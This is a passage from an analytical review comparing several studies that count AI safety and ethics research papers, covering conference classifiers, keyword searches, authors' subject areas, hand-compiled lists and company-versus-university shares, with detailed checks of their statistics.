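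Reading only titles and abstracts also means that some of the measured growth could be a change in wording. Authors have had more reason to mention safety as it has become more popular. In a 2026 paper on training methods, they might describe their results as better alignment, where in a similar paper from 2020 they would have mentioned only better performance. This is unlikely to account for much of a fivefold increase.

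Like other counts of main-track papers, the tracker leaves out preprints, company reports, forum posts and workshops, of which NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102. The developers hope to add preprints and perhaps forum posts later, and their website already has an experimental trend line for arXiv. A reliable arXiv trend line would help show whether safety's share is also rising among papers that conference reviewers haven't selected.

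## Safety and ethics papers at ten conferences, 2020 to 2025

Silva and Oduro counted the safety and ethics papers at ten conferences for a study of whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. Unlike the tracker's developers, they also tested their labels and published the results.

Silva and Oduro's corpus covers seven conferences that they call the mainstream venues and three that specialise in ethics and the social effects of AI (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The mainstream venues are four general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and three conferences on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL).

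### From 69,290 papers to 2,182

In the first pass, a language model put each paper in one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. It kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers for the second pass.

A newer version of the model then scored how central the ethics or safety concern was to each paper. A score of 1 meant a side note, 2 meant the concern was as important as the paper's other goals, and 3 meant it was the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped every paper that scored 1. This removed 990 safety papers, left 2,182, and lowered the safety share over all six years from 4.6% to 3.1%. This second pass could drop a paper but not move it to another class, so a safety paper that the first pass had classed as ethics stayed out of the safety count.

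Written rules settled the most common borderline cases:

| Subject | Counts as safety | Goes to another class |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | General insight into how models work, even very small ones | Explanations for people affected by a decision (ethics) |
| Attacks | Attacks on large language models and AI agents | Attacks on narrow image models (reliability) |
| Privacy | Extracting training data from a large language model | Training methods that protect privacy (ethics) |
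| Social bias in language models | Bias studied mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for example in red-teaming | All other work on social bias (ethics) |

As with the tracker, some of the measured growth comes from researchers who switched from image models to chatbots, because of the rule on attacks.

### How safety overtook ethics

| Year | Safety papers | All papers | Safety share |
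|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 126 | 16,935 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |
| All years | 2,182 | 69,290 | 3.1% |

Ethics papers made up 4.6% of all papers in 2020, an average of 6.4% from 2021 to 2024, and 6.0% in 2025. Ethics research therefore kept pace with the growth in total papers, but safety research grew much faster and overtook it.

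The overall lead in 2025 was only 69 papers (1,282 to 1,213), so a modest number of classification errors could reverse it. The lead at the mainstream venues was much larger, at 419 papers (1,255 to 836).

The safety share rose about 13-fold, a figure that depends heavily on the centrality test. Silva and Oduro report that before they applied the test, the share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. Adding 1.5 points to the shares for the first and last years gives a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, or only about fourfold. They treat the steady gap as evidence that their lenient first pass didn't create the trend, which is right for the increase of about six percentage points but not for the multiple.

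The three ethics venues published only 1,708 papers in six years, and 63 of them (3.7%) were safety papers. That share is slightly higher than the 3.1% at the mainstream venues, although Silva and Oduro conclude that safety research "barely enters" the ethics venues.

Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy, while FAccT and AIES published more on governance, accountability and giving affected people a say in how systems are designed.

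### Topics and evidence

The three largest safety topics were interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398). Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk had 28 papers between them, or 1.3%. The tracker also found very few papers on these four topics.

Interpretability and closely related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to under 1%, and Silva and Oduro describe it as having almost disappeared. However, the 2020 share was only six papers and the 2025 share works out to about eight, so the topic stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew.

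They also recorded each paper's methods and evidence. A paper can count in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
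| Formal audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Most ethics papers also use automated metrics, but they include studies of people about ten times as often as safety papers do. Only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers included one. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because loss of control hasn't happened, so there are no victims to interview, and interpretability research examines the inside of a model. But research on safeguards or jailbreaks could involve ordinary users.

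### Checking one model against another

Silva and Oduro had no large set of papers with known correct labels, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall. Instead, they gave samples from both passes to Gemma 4, a model from a different family, with the same instructions. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first pass and 85% of the time on the centrality test.

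Raw agreement can be misleading, because two models that passed nearly every paper would usually agree even if they picked papers at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Chance agreement is the probability that both models would pass a paper plus the probability that both would reject it (Honda and Ohyama, 2020, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*), assuming each model passes its usual fraction of papers but chooses them at random.

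Kappa was 0.89 for the first pass but only 0.46 for the centrality test. Silva and Oduro attribute the low value to the fact that 77% of papers passed. If both models had passed 77%, chance agreement would have been

0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 ≈ 0.646,

and kappa would have been (0.85 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.58. So the high pass rate accounts for only part of the problem. The rest probably comes from Gemma being more lenient. The published figures fit well if it passed about 90% of papers, as in this reconstruction for 100 papers:

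| | Gemma passes | Gemma rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study's model passes | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Study's model rejects | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two models classify 76 + 9 = 85 papers in the table the same way. Chance agreement is 0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.10 ≈ 0.716, which gives a kappa of about 0.47, almost exactly the reported value. The 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because both models reject only nine of the 24 papers that at least one of them rejects.

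A low kappa despite high agreement is common enough to have a name, the "kappa paradox", which Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) describe in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Silva and Oduro therefore also report another measure, Gwet's AC1. It has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, by assuming that raters guess on only some items and guess less when one answer is much more common. If *p* is the average fraction that the two raters pass, chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). In the reconstruction *p* is 0.835, so chance agreement is about 0.276 and

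AC1 = (0.85 − 0.276) ÷ (1 − 0.276) ≈ 0.79,

which matches the published figure.

Kappa and AC1 are equal when half the items are positive, according to Geijer and colleagues. Another label in the same study, whether an abstract mentioned harm to people, was close to that split, with about 55% of the ethics and safety papers positive. The models also agreed on this label 85% of the time, and kappa and AC1 were both 0.70.

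The AC1 of 0.79 doesn't show that the centrality test is reliable. Geijer and colleagues warn against judging AC1 by the scale researchers often use for kappa, which calls values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". For a safety count, the models need to agree on which papers to reject, and kappa reflects their disagreement about that better than AC1 does.

One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. On the centrality test, the researcher agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases, which suggests that Gemma was too lenient and that the lower count is closer to the truth. On the first pass, the researcher agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study's model had wrongly kept a paper, such as one on bias in the statistical sense, although the second pass may have removed many of these. The researcher could not catch mistakes that both models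 made this way, and because only one person reviewed the papers, we can't tell how often people would disagree.

### Whose harm the definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro draw on Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. They argue that the AI safety field repeats this mistake in deciding which harms count as catastrophes. The safety frameworks of leading AI companies focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks also cover discrimination, but most set no threshold at which racial discrimination would require the company to act, so even severe harm to Black people counts as "bias" rather than a catastrophe.

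The study found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities, while 77 ethics papers did. Some of the race-focused papers reported harm from safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that harmed speakers of African American English, but presented it as an ethics problem.

Only three of the 254 papers had abstracts that described racial harm in safety terms. One of these, *Rethinking AI Safety* (Becerra Sandoval and Jing, 2025), questions the usual comparison between AI safety and seatbelts or road rules. It proposes a community-based model of safety, with examples including the Green Book, a guide for Black motorists.

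Some of these results follow from the definition. Because the rules send most work on social bias to the ethics class, race research was bound to end up there. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and don't rest their argument on it. They rely instead on how often safety papers mention race, what words abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear. They regard all three as independent of the class labels, but that is only partly true:

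- **Mentions of race in safety papers.** This measure still depends on the labels, because the rules had already removed most work on social bias from the safety class.
- **Words for racial harm.** The model coded these separately from the class, but it knew each paper's class when it did so, which may have influenced its answers. Gemma, which also knew the class, gave the same answer for 96% of the papers that both models considered race-focused.
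- **Place of publication.** This is the best of the three, because no classifier decides where a paper appears. The ethics venues published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of the corpus. The four general AI conferences published 12% of them and 76% of the corpus. The main weakness is that the study looked for race only in papers it had already classed as ethics or safety.

The study also found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. A coding rule widens this gap too, because catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people. An abstract about preventing a disaster that could kill millions might therefore be left out of the 11%.

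None of the 91 safety papers on "harm and trustworthiness evaluations" treated race as an important topic, even though that category explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs. The data support the claim that published safety research rarely deals with racial harm. They can't show why, including whether the cause is the intellectual history that Silva and Oduro describe.

### The case for a narrow definition

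Silva and Oduro object to the narrow definition but used it because it determines which risks lead companies to act. A count based on a definition they preferred would have been weaker evidence about the field they were criticising.

The narrow definition also keeps ordinary improvements in reliability from being counted as progress on safety. It is more useful to a funder who wants to know how much research deals with loss of control or biological weapons, because a broad count would hide how few papers cover those subjects. Separate counts are also easier to add together than a combined count is to break down.

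In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe a much broader view, in which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They call this account simple and appealing, but say it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under this view, the ethics papers would also count as safety. The combined share grew about 2.4-fold, from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, compared with 13-fold under the narrow definition.

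The main problem with the narrow definition is its name. Calling this category just "safety" implies that discrimination by a hospital's algorithm is not a safety problem, and many patients would disagree. Calling it "frontier safety" avoids that implication without changing the count.

### A broader count of the same conferences

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied many of the same conferences with a broader definition of safety. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve venues, including some workshop papers and demonstrations, and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that weren't mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442.

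Papers that matched only safety keywords were classed as purely safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics keywords as purely ethics (2,959), and those that matched both as mixed (609). The purely safety papers were 2.8% of the corpus. This is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, but the two studies mostly counted different papers.

Silva and Oduro were able to match 4,317 of the papers to their own corpus. This table shows how their first pass had classified them:

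| Label in *Mind the Gap!* | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies largely agree about ethics, but Silva and Oduro classified only about a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. Most of the reliability papers are in Roytburg and Miller's safety group because their broader definition includes robustness and uncertainty. Many of the general machine-learning papers use the word "safety" in another sense, for example to describe a system that learns cautiously by trial and error.

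The table's safety column adds up to about 680 papers, but Silva and Oduro's first pass found 3,172. Some of the difference is because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 NeurIPS and ICML papers, and some is because titles didn't match. Even so, the keyword search probably missed hundreds of papers that Silva and Oduro would call safety, which can make a count low even when the definition is broad.

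### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two fields are by linking researchers who had written papers together. The network included only the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the set, and 83.1% of the links joined people in the same field.

The 17% of links that cross between the safety and ethics camps must involve people with a mixed record, who make up 51% of the network. The study describes these links as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But a joint paper has only one label, so a researcher with only safety papers can't have written one with a researcher who has only ethics papers. The published percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, which suggests that each mixed researcher was counted in the camp they leaned toward.

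The method also exaggerates the separation. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count toward both of their scores, which pushes them toward the same camp. This matters most for researchers with only two or three papers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels or links they had shuffled at random, but shuffling breaks the connection between joint papers and labels, so the comparison can't correct for this. The fields are probably separate to some extent, but less than the 83% figure suggests.

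They also found that contact between safety and ethics research depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of researchers lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so nearly all of this concentration seems to come from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, rather than from anything specific to safety or ethics.

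There is also some evidence that the fields are becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of companies and research groups. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were across the two fields. The similarity rose over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers.

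The study also used titles and abstracts to identify the risks each paper addressed. Ethics and safety researchers were both concerned about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, though often for different reasons. On benchmarks, for instance, ethics researchers asked about fairness, while safety researchers asked about misuse and loss of control.

The texts have grown more similar, but that doesn't necessarily mean safety researchers have taken up the concerns of ethics. In Silva and Oduro's data, the share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people rose only from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. The texts may have become more alike partly because both fields now study language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that it may also be because researchers in both fields now use AI to help write their papers.

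## Counts from keywords, authors' own labels and hand-made lists

The tracker's developers, like Silva and Oduro, used a language model to classify every paper. Researchers can also count safety research by searching for particular words, using the subject area that authors choose for their own papers, or compiling a list by hand. These methods produce different errors from a language model, so they are a useful check on it.

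### Keywords in Stanford's AI Index

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of Stanford HAI's yearly survey, counts papers on "responsible AI" at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, FAccT and AIES. Responsible AI covers much of AI ethics as well as safety. The count rose from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025.

The researchers search for 62 terms in four groups:

| Group | Examples of search terms | Papers, 2024 | Papers, 2025 |
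|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | safety, security, attacks, red teaming, fraud detection | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | discrimination, group fairness, bias mitigation, justice | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | interpretability, explainable AI, auditing, causality | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | differential privacy, machine unlearning, data protection | 186 | 248 |
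| All responsible AI, each paper once | | 1,278 | 1,521 |

A paper can belong to several groups, so the group counts add up to more than the total. Security and safety, which Stanford HAI calls the fastest-growing group, added the most papers, but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% compared with 23%.

According to Stanford HAI, people check the papers that match the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model checks the other matches using the title and abstract. These checks can remove false matches, but they can't recover a paper that matches none of the keywords. The published list includes "unfair" but not "fairness" on its own, and has no entry for "alignment" or "jailbreak". It also puts "audits" under security and "audit" under transparency, so a paper's group could depend on whether it uses the plural.

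### From the keyword count to a safety share

In 2025, responsible AI made up 7.6% of papers at ICLR, 7.7% at ICML and 8.0% at both NeurIPS and AAAI. It made up 55% at AIES and 67% at FAccT, the two specialised conferences.

Stanford HAI doesn't give a separate share for security and safety, but it is possible to estimate one. Across all six conferences, 641 of the 1,521 responsible-AI papers were in that group, or 42%. If the same was true at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where responsible AI averaged about 7.8%, the safety share there was

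7.8% × 0.42 ≈ 3.3%.

The real figure is probably a little higher, because FAccT and AIES publish relatively more on ethics, which lowers the 42%. But it can't be much above 5%, because even if all 641 papers had appeared at the three large conferences, they would have made up only 5.2% of the 12,249 papers accepted there.

The tracker's figure for the same three conferences and the same year is 6.1%, even though its definition of safety is narrower in most respects. Most of the gap probably comes from interpretability, which Stanford HAI puts under transparency, and alignment training, which it counts as safety only if a paper contains another of the terms. Those two subjects make up 48% of the tracker's safety papers over all years. Without them, its 6.1% would fall to about 3.2%, almost the same as the keyword estimate. The close match is partly luck, since Stanford HAI also counts subjects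 such as fraud detection that the tracker would leave out.

Adding "alignment" to the list would create a different problem, because it would also count papers that aren't about safety. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, sorted roughly 2,260 papers on language models into overlapping topics. It found 225 on safety, jailbreaks or red-teaming, and 503 on alignment or on training models with human preferences. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,357 papers, so the safety topic alone would be 4.2% of the conference and the two topics together up to 13.6%. Much of that increase would be false hits, since many papers on preference training aim mainly to make chatbots more useful.

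### Why the keyword share stayed flat

Stanford HAI reports that the responsible-AI share at the general conferences has stayed flat since 2019. The number of papers in its security and safety group grew about fourfold over that time, from 162 to 641. The total number of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR grew 4.5-fold, so the safety share by this measure has hardly changed and may have fallen slightly. In the tracker's data, by contrast, the safety share at those three conferences rose from 0.3% to 6.1%.

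The two results differ mostly because their starting counts differ. In 2019, the keyword search found 162 security and safety papers, while the tracker found nine safety papers. Many of the 162 were presumably about attacks on image classifiers, which match Stanford's terms but fall outside frontier safety. The word "attacks" also matches work on chatbots, so the keyword count doesn't treat the switch from image models to chatbots as growth in safety research. But it can miss new kinds of safety work described in new words, and these have grown most since 2023.

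Some of the other trends in Stanford's figures are hard to believe. The responsible-AI share at AAAI fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. The number of responsible-AI papers from the United States fell by exactly half, from 788 to 394, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this reversal consistent with China's overall lead in AI publishing.

The 2025 figures are plausible on their own. In Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, China also appears about twice as often as the United States. But China's overall lead did not begin in 2025, so it can't easily explain why American output halved in a year when the total grew by 19%. A change in how the researchers assigned papers to countries seems a more likely cause.

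### Subject areas chosen by authors

Authors choose a primary subject area when they submit a paper to ICLR. In 2026 one of the choices was "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". OpenReview, the website that hosts the submissions, records the choice, so anyone can count the papers in each area without a classifier.

The conference's own totals provide the denominators:

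| ICLR | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Accepted | 3,704 | 5,357 | +45% |
| Acceptance rate | 32% | 27% | |

The main advantage of this method is that it also covers rejected papers. Subject areas could therefore help show whether reviewers have become more favourable to safety papers, which the tracker can't do. As an invented example, suppose 1,500 of the 2026 submissions were in the mixed area and ICLR accepted 450 of them. The area would make up 7.7% of submissions but 8.4% of accepted papers, because its 30% acceptance rate would be higher than the conference's 27%.

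Anyone making this comparison has to decide whether to include papers that never got a full set of reviews or a final decision. Paper Copilot lists 5,096 withdrawn papers and 903 that the organisers rejected without review, together about 30% of submissions. If authors in some areas withdraw more often than others, leaving these papers out would change the comparison.

The mixed area shows roughly how much ICLR research its authors consider to be mainly about the social effects and risks of AI, but not how much of that is safety research. Submissions in the area in 2026 included an attack on image-compression software and a way to train a model on data from many devices while keeping the data private, neither of which has much to do with frontier safety. The area's share of papers could stay at 8% for five years while safety grew from a small part of it to most of it and work on privacy and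 fairness shrank.

The safety share could also be larger than the area's share, because many safety papers are filed under other areas. ICLR lists "visualization or interpretation of learned representations" as a separate topic, and interpretability is the largest subdomain in the tracker. Safety papers on language models can also go under language-model topics. For example, a 2026 conference paper on training models to balance conflicting human preferences has "AI Safety" as a keyword but large language models as its subject area.

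That paper is an example of the main error in using authors' own labels. Authors can choose only one primary area, and they may choose the one they think will bring them the most suitable reviewers. But they know what the whole paper is about, so a fashionable mention of safety in the abstract is less likely to mislead them than to mislead a classifier that sees only the title and abstract.

Rewording an area can also change the count. ICLR's public list of topics for 2026 describes the mixed category as "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", without the word "alignment". An author working on preference training might well pass over that description but choose the longer one on the submission form. Anyone comparing counts over several years would need to check that the options had stayed the same.

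A category that names only alignment would be easier to interpret, though some borderline cases would remain. AAAI had a special track on AI alignment in 2026. *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), a listing in the computer-science bibliography dblp, includes one paper on aligning language models and another on explainable AI. Silva and Oduro's rules would probably put the explainable AI paper in their reliability and explainability class.

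Authors also add keywords in their own words. These can be narrower than broad categories, but they are hard to count because authors name the same topic differently. Paper Copilot's most frequent keywords for ICLR 2026 include "Large Language Models" (1,053 uses), "LLM" (726), "Large Language Model" (459), "large language models" (382) and "LLMs" (329). A search for only the most common spelling would find 36% of these uses. Safety has even more names, since authors might write "alignment", "trustworthy AI" or "red teaming" instead.

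### Concordia AI's list of Chinese papers

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, counts Chinese technical papers on frontier safety. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months. Concordia AI announced a new edition in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, in July 2026. The new edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

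The topics Concordia AI highlighted in 2024 show roughly what it means by frontier safety. They include the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models, and unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. (Stanford HAI counts machine unlearning as privacy research.) Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, has also covered papers on making protein models safe and on the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

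Concordia AI's average of 15 a month covers a much smaller field than ETO's broad definition of safety, which gives an average of about 94 Chinese articles a month for 2019 to 2024. Concordia AI's dates fall within that period, so the difference in dates can't explain such a large gap.

Concordia AI's figures are counts with no denominator, so they don't show safety's share of research. The count rose from 36 to 57 in ten months, an increase of 58%, equivalent to about 74% in a year. Submissions to ICLR grew by 68% between the 2025 and 2026 conferences. If Chinese AI research as a whole grew about as fast as ICLR submissions, frontier safety's share of it barely changed. ICLR is only one international conference, so this comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate the share.

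A suitable denominator for Concordia AI's count would have to cover the same months and kinds of publication, and use the same rule for papers with both Chinese and foreign authors. ETO's total for China would not reliably meet any of these conditions.

Single months are also a weak basis for a growth rate. If papers appeared at random at a steady rate of 46 a month, the monthly count would typically differ from 46 by about seven. A difference of 21 between two months is probably too big to be due to chance alone, but the underlying growth could easily be much less than 58%, or much more. Conference deadlines add to the variation, because researchers often post preprints around the time they submit. The increase from 15 a month in 2024 is more convincing, since it is nearly fourfold and starts from a six-month average.

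People who compile a list by hand can see that a paper on "safe" robot navigation has nothing to do with frontier safety, or that a paper on protein models does, whatever its wording. Keyword searches often misclassify such papers. However, people compiling lists typically overlook researchers they don't know about. Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026. Some of that increase is surely real, but if its staff also got better at finding relevant groups, the number of papers on the list would have grown even if Chinese researchers had published no more than before.

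A list like this gives details about the field that a share leaves out. EconoTimes reports that 20 of the 28 groups are at universities and that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers. Such details are probably more useful to a funder looking for Chinese safety researchers to support, or to a foreign lab looking for collaborators, than knowing whether frontier safety makes up 1% or 2% of Chinese AI research.

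## Five companies and six universities compared

Strauss and colleagues compared companies and universities directly. Most of the counts so far can't show whether the two give safety different weight, because they cover whole fields or conferences. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as "safety and reliability" research. The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington.

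### Collecting and labelling the papers

The researchers kept OpenAlex papers whose title or abstract contained "language model", "LLM", "GPT", "BERT" (an early Google language model), "transformer" (the design behind most language models), "generative model" or "foundation model". They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly using a list that Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had compiled.

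They then searched titles and abstracts for 23 words, including "safety", "bias", "evaluation", "control" and "trust", which roughly halved the set. OpenAI language models rejected most of the remaining papers and put each of the others in one of eight categories:

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Benchmarks and audits of a model's abilities, risks and flaws |
| Alignment | Making models functional, helpful and harmless; deception and power-seeking |
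| Interpretability and transparency | Explaining how models reach their results |
| Privacy and security | Attacks, data poisoning, theft of models, loss of privacy |
| Ethics and bias | Unfair treatment of groups, especially marginalised ones |
| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and company disclosures |
| Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risks from AI systems that act on their own or with one another |
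| Post-deployment risks and model traits | Addictive, persuasive or flattering products; misuse for commercial gain |

The definition covers a product's whole life, including harms from a chatbot already on sale. It is also broad enough that a paper on making a chatbot more helpful could count as alignment and a benchmark of a model's abilities could count as testing, though neither has much to do with harm. This breadth is probably one reason the companies' 16% is so far above the conference tracker's 6.1% for 2025. In the 2026 journal version, Strauss and colleagues call the same 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research, which describes them better.

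They give no figures for precision or recall. The initial keyword search probably also missed some relevant papers, since an abstract about "jailbreaks" that used none of the 23 keywords would not have reached the language model.

### Fractional authorship

Many of the papers have authors from several institutions. *Fractional authorship* divides the credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their number of authors. Suppose a paper has ten authors: four at Google DeepMind, three at Stanford, one at MIT and two at a university outside the study. Google DeepMind gets 0.4 of a paper, Stanford 0.3 and MIT 0.1. The companies in the study therefore get a total of 0.4, as do the universities in the study, and the remaining 0.2 is not counted. If the paper has 50 citations, Google DeepMind gets 20 of them, Stanford 15 and MIT 5.

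Every author counts equally, whether they led the project or ran one experiment. Authors with more than one affiliation count for only one institution, with priority given to institutions in the study. A researcher who lists both Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto would count entirely for Google DeepMind.

The adjustment reduces the 9,439 papers to the equivalent of 5,105. Most of the lost credit probably belongs to co-authors outside the eleven institutions, because Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between their companies and universities. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints on arXiv, also found that papers with both academic and industry authors were typically only 23% to 37% as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random. Correcting for papers with unknown affiliations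 raised that range to 33% to 47%.

### The shares and a misleading table

The study's main table gives these unadjusted counts:

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety & Reliability | 795 | 383 |
| All Generative AI | 6,104 | 2,157 |

The second row, "All Generative AI", must exclude the safety papers, so their share can't be calculated by dividing by that row alone. Its counts of 6,104 and 2,157 add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of the total of 9,439, and 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers. The same is true of the table of adjusted counts, where the safety row (438 and 255) and the "all" row (3,140 and 1,272) have to be added together to match the totals of 3,578 and 1,527 elsewhere in the paper.

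The choice of reading makes a noticeable difference:

| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted, safety papers added to the total | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Unadjusted, second row taken as the total | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| Adjusted, safety papers added to the total | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| Adjusted, second row taken as the total | 13.9% | 20.0% |

Strauss and colleagues report adjusted shares of 12% for universities and 16% for companies, so they evidently used the correct total, although 16.7% would normally round to 17%. The companies have the higher share with either total, but the wrong total increases their adjusted lead from 4.5 percentage points to 6.1.

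Adjusting for authorship raises the companies' share because they write more of their safety papers themselves. After the adjustment, a company safety paper counts as 0.67 of a paper on average, compared with 0.59 for the companies' other papers.

The companies' figure mostly reflects Google's research. "Google DeepMind" here includes the rest of Google, and it accounts for 969 of the 1,527 adjusted papers, or 63%. Microsoft has 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. The average is therefore a poor guide to any company with fewer papers, although one that published almost only safety research could have raised it by about three percentage points.

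### Alignment, testing and the gap after release

Alignment and testing dominated the companies' safety research, and both grew quickly over the period. The companies published little on policy, AI agents or how products behave in use. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

Strauss and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap in research on deployed systems, those already in use by people and businesses. A model can behave differently after release because customers adapt it, connect it to other software and use it for months at a time. Testing papers rarely address this. The researchers used two language models to sort the testing papers, and the models classified only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with deployed systems, though they left many papers unclassified.

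To measure the gap, the researchers searched all the generative-AI papers, not just the safety papers, for words related to eight high-risk subjects. The percentages here are shares of each group's adjusted total:

| Subject | Examples of search terms | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing, spam | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
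| Finance | finance, financial | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Commercial uses | advertisements, hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Any of the eight | | 217 (6.1%) | 67 (4.4%) |

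The universities' lead comes from medicine and misinformation. Companies published relatively more on accuracy, and the two groups differed little on behaviour, disclosure or copyright. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, so some of the universities' lead in medicine may not reflect greater concern about risk.

These word lists are a crude test of whether a paper is about deployed systems. The medicine list leaves out "patient" and "medical", so it must miss many papers, while "spam" would match an ordinary paper on filtering email. A study of real conversations with a chatbot might match none of the lists. Still, it is striking that no paper in the set dealt with addiction to AI systems or relationships with them, and that only four covered moderation and filtering, two of them about advertisements on Google.

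Strauss misdescribed the 4% in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers. The summary states that 96% of the companies' "safety" output is limited to concerns that arise before release. But the 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, so the other 96% includes work on making models faster or more capable.

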